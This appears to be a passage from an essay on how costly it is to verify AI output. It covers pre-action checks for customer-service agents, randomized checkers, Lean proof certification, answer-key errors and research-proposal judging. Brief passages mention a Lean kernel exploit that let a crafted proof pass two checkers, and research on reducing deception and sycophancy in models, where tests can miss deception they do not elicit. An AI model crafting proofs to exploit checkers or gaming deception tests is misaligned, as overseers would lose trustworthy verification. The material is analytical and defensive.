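How much compute judging takes relative to acting depends on how often the agent reread its screenshots. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and sees one new screenshot at each. If it rereads all the earlier screenshots every time, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 images. A judge that reads each screenshot once processes 100, or about 2% as many. If the agent looks only at the latest screenshot, it also processes 100 images, so judging takes about as much compute as acting.

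The experts in the 2026 audit spent a total of 10.8 minutes on each task. At $60 an hour, this human review would cost $10.80 per task, about 125 times the 8.6 cents the agent cost per task in *τ²-Bench*.

### Checks before the agent acts

Checking the final state is too late if the agent can't undo what it did, so the check has to come before the action. Once a customer gives up a seat, for example, the airline may sell it to someone else, and a real booking system can't be reset the way a benchmark can.

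Such checks needn't interrupt every step. Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14–18% of agents' steps changed anything. Their system, SABER, pauses before each of these steps, reminds the agent of the relevant rules and describes the proposed change to the customer, who must confirm it. It also removes old material from the agent's working context. On τ-bench, the combination raised one Qwen model's success rate by 28% in relative terms on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks, and Claude's by 9% and 7%. These figures don't show how much the confirmation alone contributed.

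Customers can confirm that a change is what they want, but not that the policy allows it. A customer who asks for a forbidden refund will still confirm it. A program can check some of the policy's rules by looking up the ticket type, the owner of the booking and the price. If a copy of the database exists, the program can also make the change there and test properties of the result before changing the real booking.

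Checking each action separately is still not enough for the upgrade. The agent might charge the customer for a better cabin, then discover that the later flight is full. Both the upgrade and the refusal to book the flight follow the rules, but the customer has paid for an upgrade that doesn't help. Before taking the first payment, the agent needs to check that the later flight has a seat and get the customer's consent to the total price.

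False alarms also add up over a sequence of actions. If a check wrongly blocks 5% of correct changes and a task needs six changes, the check will interrupt 26% of the runs in which the agent does everything right (1 − 0.95^6). Somebody then has to review those runs while the customer waits.

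## Mathematical proofs and research proposals: what a check costs

Reviewing an agent's work can take far more effort than doing it, but some mathematical results take very little effort to check. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) without multiplying them again.

### Checking a product with random numbers

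To get one entry of the product AB, a program multiplies a row of A by a column of B, item by item, and adds up the results. For n × n matrices, this ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. Suppose the program returns a matrix C. Freivalds' test draws a random list r of n zeros and ones and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, and each trial does this three times. If C is the true product, the two sides always match.

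For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | flag |
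| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | flag |

The wrong product passes the check for two of the four lists, and a wrong product of any size passes for at most half. If C is wrong, some entry differs from the true one by an amount d. If every digit of r stays fixed except the one that multiplies this entry, switching that digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by d, so the gap can't be zero for both values.

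A wrong product therefore has at most a (1/2)^20 chance, or one in 1,048,576, of passing 20 independent trials. If the arithmetic is exact, the test never rejects a correct product. With rounded decimals, the tester has to tolerate small differences, so the test can miss small errors.

Twenty trials take 60n² multiplications, which is 60/n times as many as the standard way of computing the product. The check therefore takes 30 times as many multiplications as the product in the 2 × 2 example, but only 6% as many for n = 1,000 and 0.6% for n = 10,000. Faster ways of multiplying reduce this advantage. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) recounts that OpenAI found a method in October 2026 whose operation count grows roughly as n^2.25. In November, OpenAI proved that no method built from the four arithmetic operations can use fewer than n^2.25/2 multiplications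 and divisions. For large enough matrices, checking therefore still takes less computation than any such method of multiplying.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker examines one output of a program. The checker must almost always accept the output if the program is right on every input, and must almost always reject the output if it is wrong. If the output is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject it. The checker may run the program again on inputs it chooses, as a metamorphic test does, but apart from those runs it must do much less work than the program.

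One of their checkers tests a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from their labels. No short proof of a "no" answer was known. If the program returns "no", the checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and runs the program to see whether the result matches G. If the networks differ, a correct program's answer always agrees with the coin toss. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one was chosen, so the program's answer agrees with the toss only half the time. After 20 tosses, a wrong "no" has about one chance in a million of passing.

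### What Lean checks, and what people still have to read

A proof also lets a reader confirm a result without having discovered it, but the reader may need weeks to do so. The proof language Lean makes the job mechanical by recording every logical step. This is a complete Lean proof that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true:

```
theorem step (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

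Here p is a proof of P, and h is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so "h p" is a proof of Q. Lean's kernel, a small program that only checks such expressions, confirms that p is what h requires and that the result proves the stated theorem. Longer proofs work the same way, with more steps.

The kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found. Users mostly write proofs with tactics, programs that search for the steps. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks the tactic's output. The same applies when a language model writes the proof. Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, gives this as the reason Lean suits mathematics done with AI.

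On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s, with Lean versions. The theorem compares two quantities that can be computed from a matrix. For the matrix A above, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent has the same terms but only plus signs, so it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that additions and multiplications suffice to compute the determinant, and that their number grows only as a polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

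2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

operations for some constant c, with logarithms to base 2. The power of n keeps rising as n grows, so the total eventually exceeds any polynomial. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version about 73,000 lines. No mathematician had checked the proof when it came out, but with the Lean version, no one needs to do so to establish that the proof is correct. People do still have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. For instance, Fortnow's definition of a circuit lets a computation reuse intermediate results any number of times. If a Lean definition accidentally ruled this out, the proof would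 still compile, but it would establish a weaker theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would be discovered because nobody could complete a proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If its conditions were n ≥ 3 and n < 3, no number would meet them, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

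Buzzard describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof compiles, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

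A Lean file can also prove something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

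For high-stakes cases, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted setting, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. It can also pass the proof to a second, separately written checker. In July, Lean's developers fixed a fault in the kernel that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). The second checker didn't share this fault but had a different bug, and the person who found the kernel fault showed that one crafted proof could exploit both.

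Such attacks have to be deliberate, and Lean certificates have a good record so far. As of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had one, while several results without one had been withdrawn, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Formal proofs are much longer than prose ones. The ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, which Fortnow discusses in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The VP ≠ VNP proof has about 1,000 lines of Lean for each page of the paper. Udinmwen reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem turned a 129-page paper into 13 million lines in 11 days, or about 100,000 lines per page. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on them, and compiling them took a machine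 with 96 processor cores. But AI now writes the formal text and computers check it, so the extra length takes computing power and hardly any human time.

### Proofs written in prose

A prose proof leaves out steps that its author considers obvious, and a reader has to supply them. Three papers without Lean code in OpenAI's October release turned out to have a sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them.

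In the First Proof exercise of February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own unfinished or unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI at first thought its proof for one of the questions was probably right, but changed its mind after outside experts studied it. The organizers' own proofs couldn't settle such cases automatically, because a model may prove the same theorem in a different way, and then somebody has to read every step.

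Even a certified proof can take experts weeks to understand. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, along with a Lean version. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, describes how Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks doing little but studying the proof, with help from colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. The internal OpenAI model that produced it had averaged about three hours of computing per solved problem. Moshkovitz spent those weeks finding out why the proof works, which the Lean version does not explain and which mathematicians need to know to use its ideas elsewhere.

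Pressure on reviewers has already changed the rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The 2027 programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The conference's public list still had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. If a paper takes reviewers 20 hours in total, the load has risen from about 16,000 hours to 33,300.

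Making the video takes an hour or two for an author who understands the proof and much longer for anyone who doesn't. The video is little evidence that the proof is right. A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar approach to hiring, reproduced in Computational Complexity. They suggest that departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test the candidate's understanding of them, for example in a blackboard talk.

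### Answer keys with mistakes in them

A calculation with a single final answer is easier to mark than a proof, as long as the stored answer is correct. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

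The better the model, the more often this will happen. Take a key that is wrong on 6% of questions, and assume that the model and the key err independently and never give the same wrong answer:

| | Model right on 60% | Model right on 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that disagree with the key | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| Disagreements in which the model is right | 8% | 75% |

A tester can trust the answer key when marking the weaker model, but three in four of the stronger model's apparent errors are errors in the key, and the stronger model would score only about 92%.

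As with software patches, researchers usually re-examine only the answers marked wrong. This can raise a score but never lower it, because mistakes the model shares with the answer key go unnoticed. A fairer audit would also re-examine a random sample of the answers that matched the key.

### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal has no final answer to compare with an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Each of 92 questions presented two proposals, and the model had to pick the one experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

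Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a judge who guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and the best of several guessers will score higher than a typical one. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. Models of this generation have proved famous conjectures, so being good at solving problems evidently hasn't made them equally good at predicting experts' preferences in research.

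The human figure shows that the labels are uncertain too. If two experts each independently identify the better proposal 87% of the time, they will agree on about 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13²), and a perfect judge would match either expert's labels only 87% of the time. A model that disagrees with a label may therefore be right, but nobody can tell from the label alone.

AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try an idea, measure the failure again and keep whatever helped, so they didn't need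 good judgement about what would work.

The measurement is still a partial oracle, because a method can lower the score on a test of deception without reducing any deception that the test doesn't elicit. Someone had also already decided which ten failures deserved attention and how to measure them, which is closer to what a judge has to do in *TASTE*.

### When generation gets cheaper and checking doesn't

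Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of writing a paper used to filter out much unreliable work before anyone reviewed it. AI has weakened that filter by making plausible papers easier to produce, but it has not made them correspondingly easier to check. Review stays manageable only while the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, does not exceed the research community's capacity.

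Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to solve the problem, because paper mills and careless authors can go on using unreliable models however good the best ones become. This argument is convincing. Ma also holds that checking a complex claim is harder to spread over many workers than producing a plausible one, but that depends on the form of the claim. Lean proofs divide easily into parts, and with AI they take little effort to write or check, but most of science has no equivalent of a formal proof.

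Ma's remedy borrows from Lean projects, where mathematicians split a long theorem into a diagram of smaller claims that different people can work on. Authors would publish a similar "blueprint" with each paper, listing its claims, evidence and assumptions and showing which support which. At present, every reviewer has to reconstruct this structure from the prose. If a blueprint takes an author 20 hours and saves each checker five, it takes four checkers to recover the author's time, and a paper checked by only three people would take more time overall. A blueprint also records only what the author says supports a claim. A model could produce a clear diagram for a bad argument, though the flaw might be easier to find.

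Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. New discoveries become rarer as the system uses up the easy ones, but wrong candidates don't. Let M be the share of candidates that are both new and valid, U the share that are invalid, r the chance that the check accepts a valid candidate, and δ the chance that it accepts an invalid one. The system adds more errors than discoveries when

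δU > rM.

Here is an example with 1,000 candidates at each stage, where r is 90% and δ is 5%:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| New and valid | 100 | 10 |
| Valid but already known | 500 | 590 |
| Invalid | 400 | 400 |
| New discoveries accepted | 90 | 9 |
| Invalid candidates accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Share of additions that are wrong | 18% | 69% |

The check is equally good at both stages, but to hold the share of errors at 18%, δ would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%. Lean's δ is close to zero, so a system that proves theorems can continue long after the easy ones have run out, unlike a system that relies on a model's opinion of its hypotheses.

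Avestimehr and colleagues show that if the chance of generating the k-th easiest discovery is proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1, the number of candidates needed to make D discoveries grows as D^α. When α is 2, ten times as many discoveries require about 100 times as many candidates. Every candidate needs a check, so the amount of checking grows at the same rate.

### When checking means doing the work again

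An answer is easy to check when it comes with a short certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm the answer quickly. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 names can confirm it by looking up 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, there is no comparable list to look up, and the obvious way to check that answer is to repeat the search.

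Many of the things people ask of AI systems have this negative form. A report that a program has no security hole, or that no earlier study has tested an idea, can at best list the places searched. One counterexample would refute it, but confirming it means searching again. Blum and Kannan's network checker avoided this difficulty by shuffling the input in a way that left the problem unchanged, but nobody knows of an equivalent operation for a scientific literature.

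When an answer has no certificate, a tester can compare it with a reference, and the expert time per answer then depends on how often the reference is reused. If experts spend an eight-hour day on each of 50 physics problems and the resulting key is used to mark 100 models, each answer takes about five minutes of expert time. A physicist who asks a model for one new calculation has no key. Repeating the calculation by hand takes the whole day, which at $100 an hour costs about 270 times the $3 paid for the model's answer. The physicist's result is only a pseudo-oracle, since it may be the one that is wrong. Maintainers who review patches and fact-checkers are in a similar position, and fact-checking can cost over 100 times as much as writing the article.

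In other cases, the right answer becomes available too late to be useful. A forecaster can check a forecast at no cost by waiting for the outcome, but testing a research proposal means spending months carrying it out. A proposal that a model wrote for a few dollars may need a $50,000 experiment to test. Comparing two proposals properly would mean carrying out both, but a laboratory normally funds only the one it prefers, so a reviewer who rejects a good proposal may never find out.
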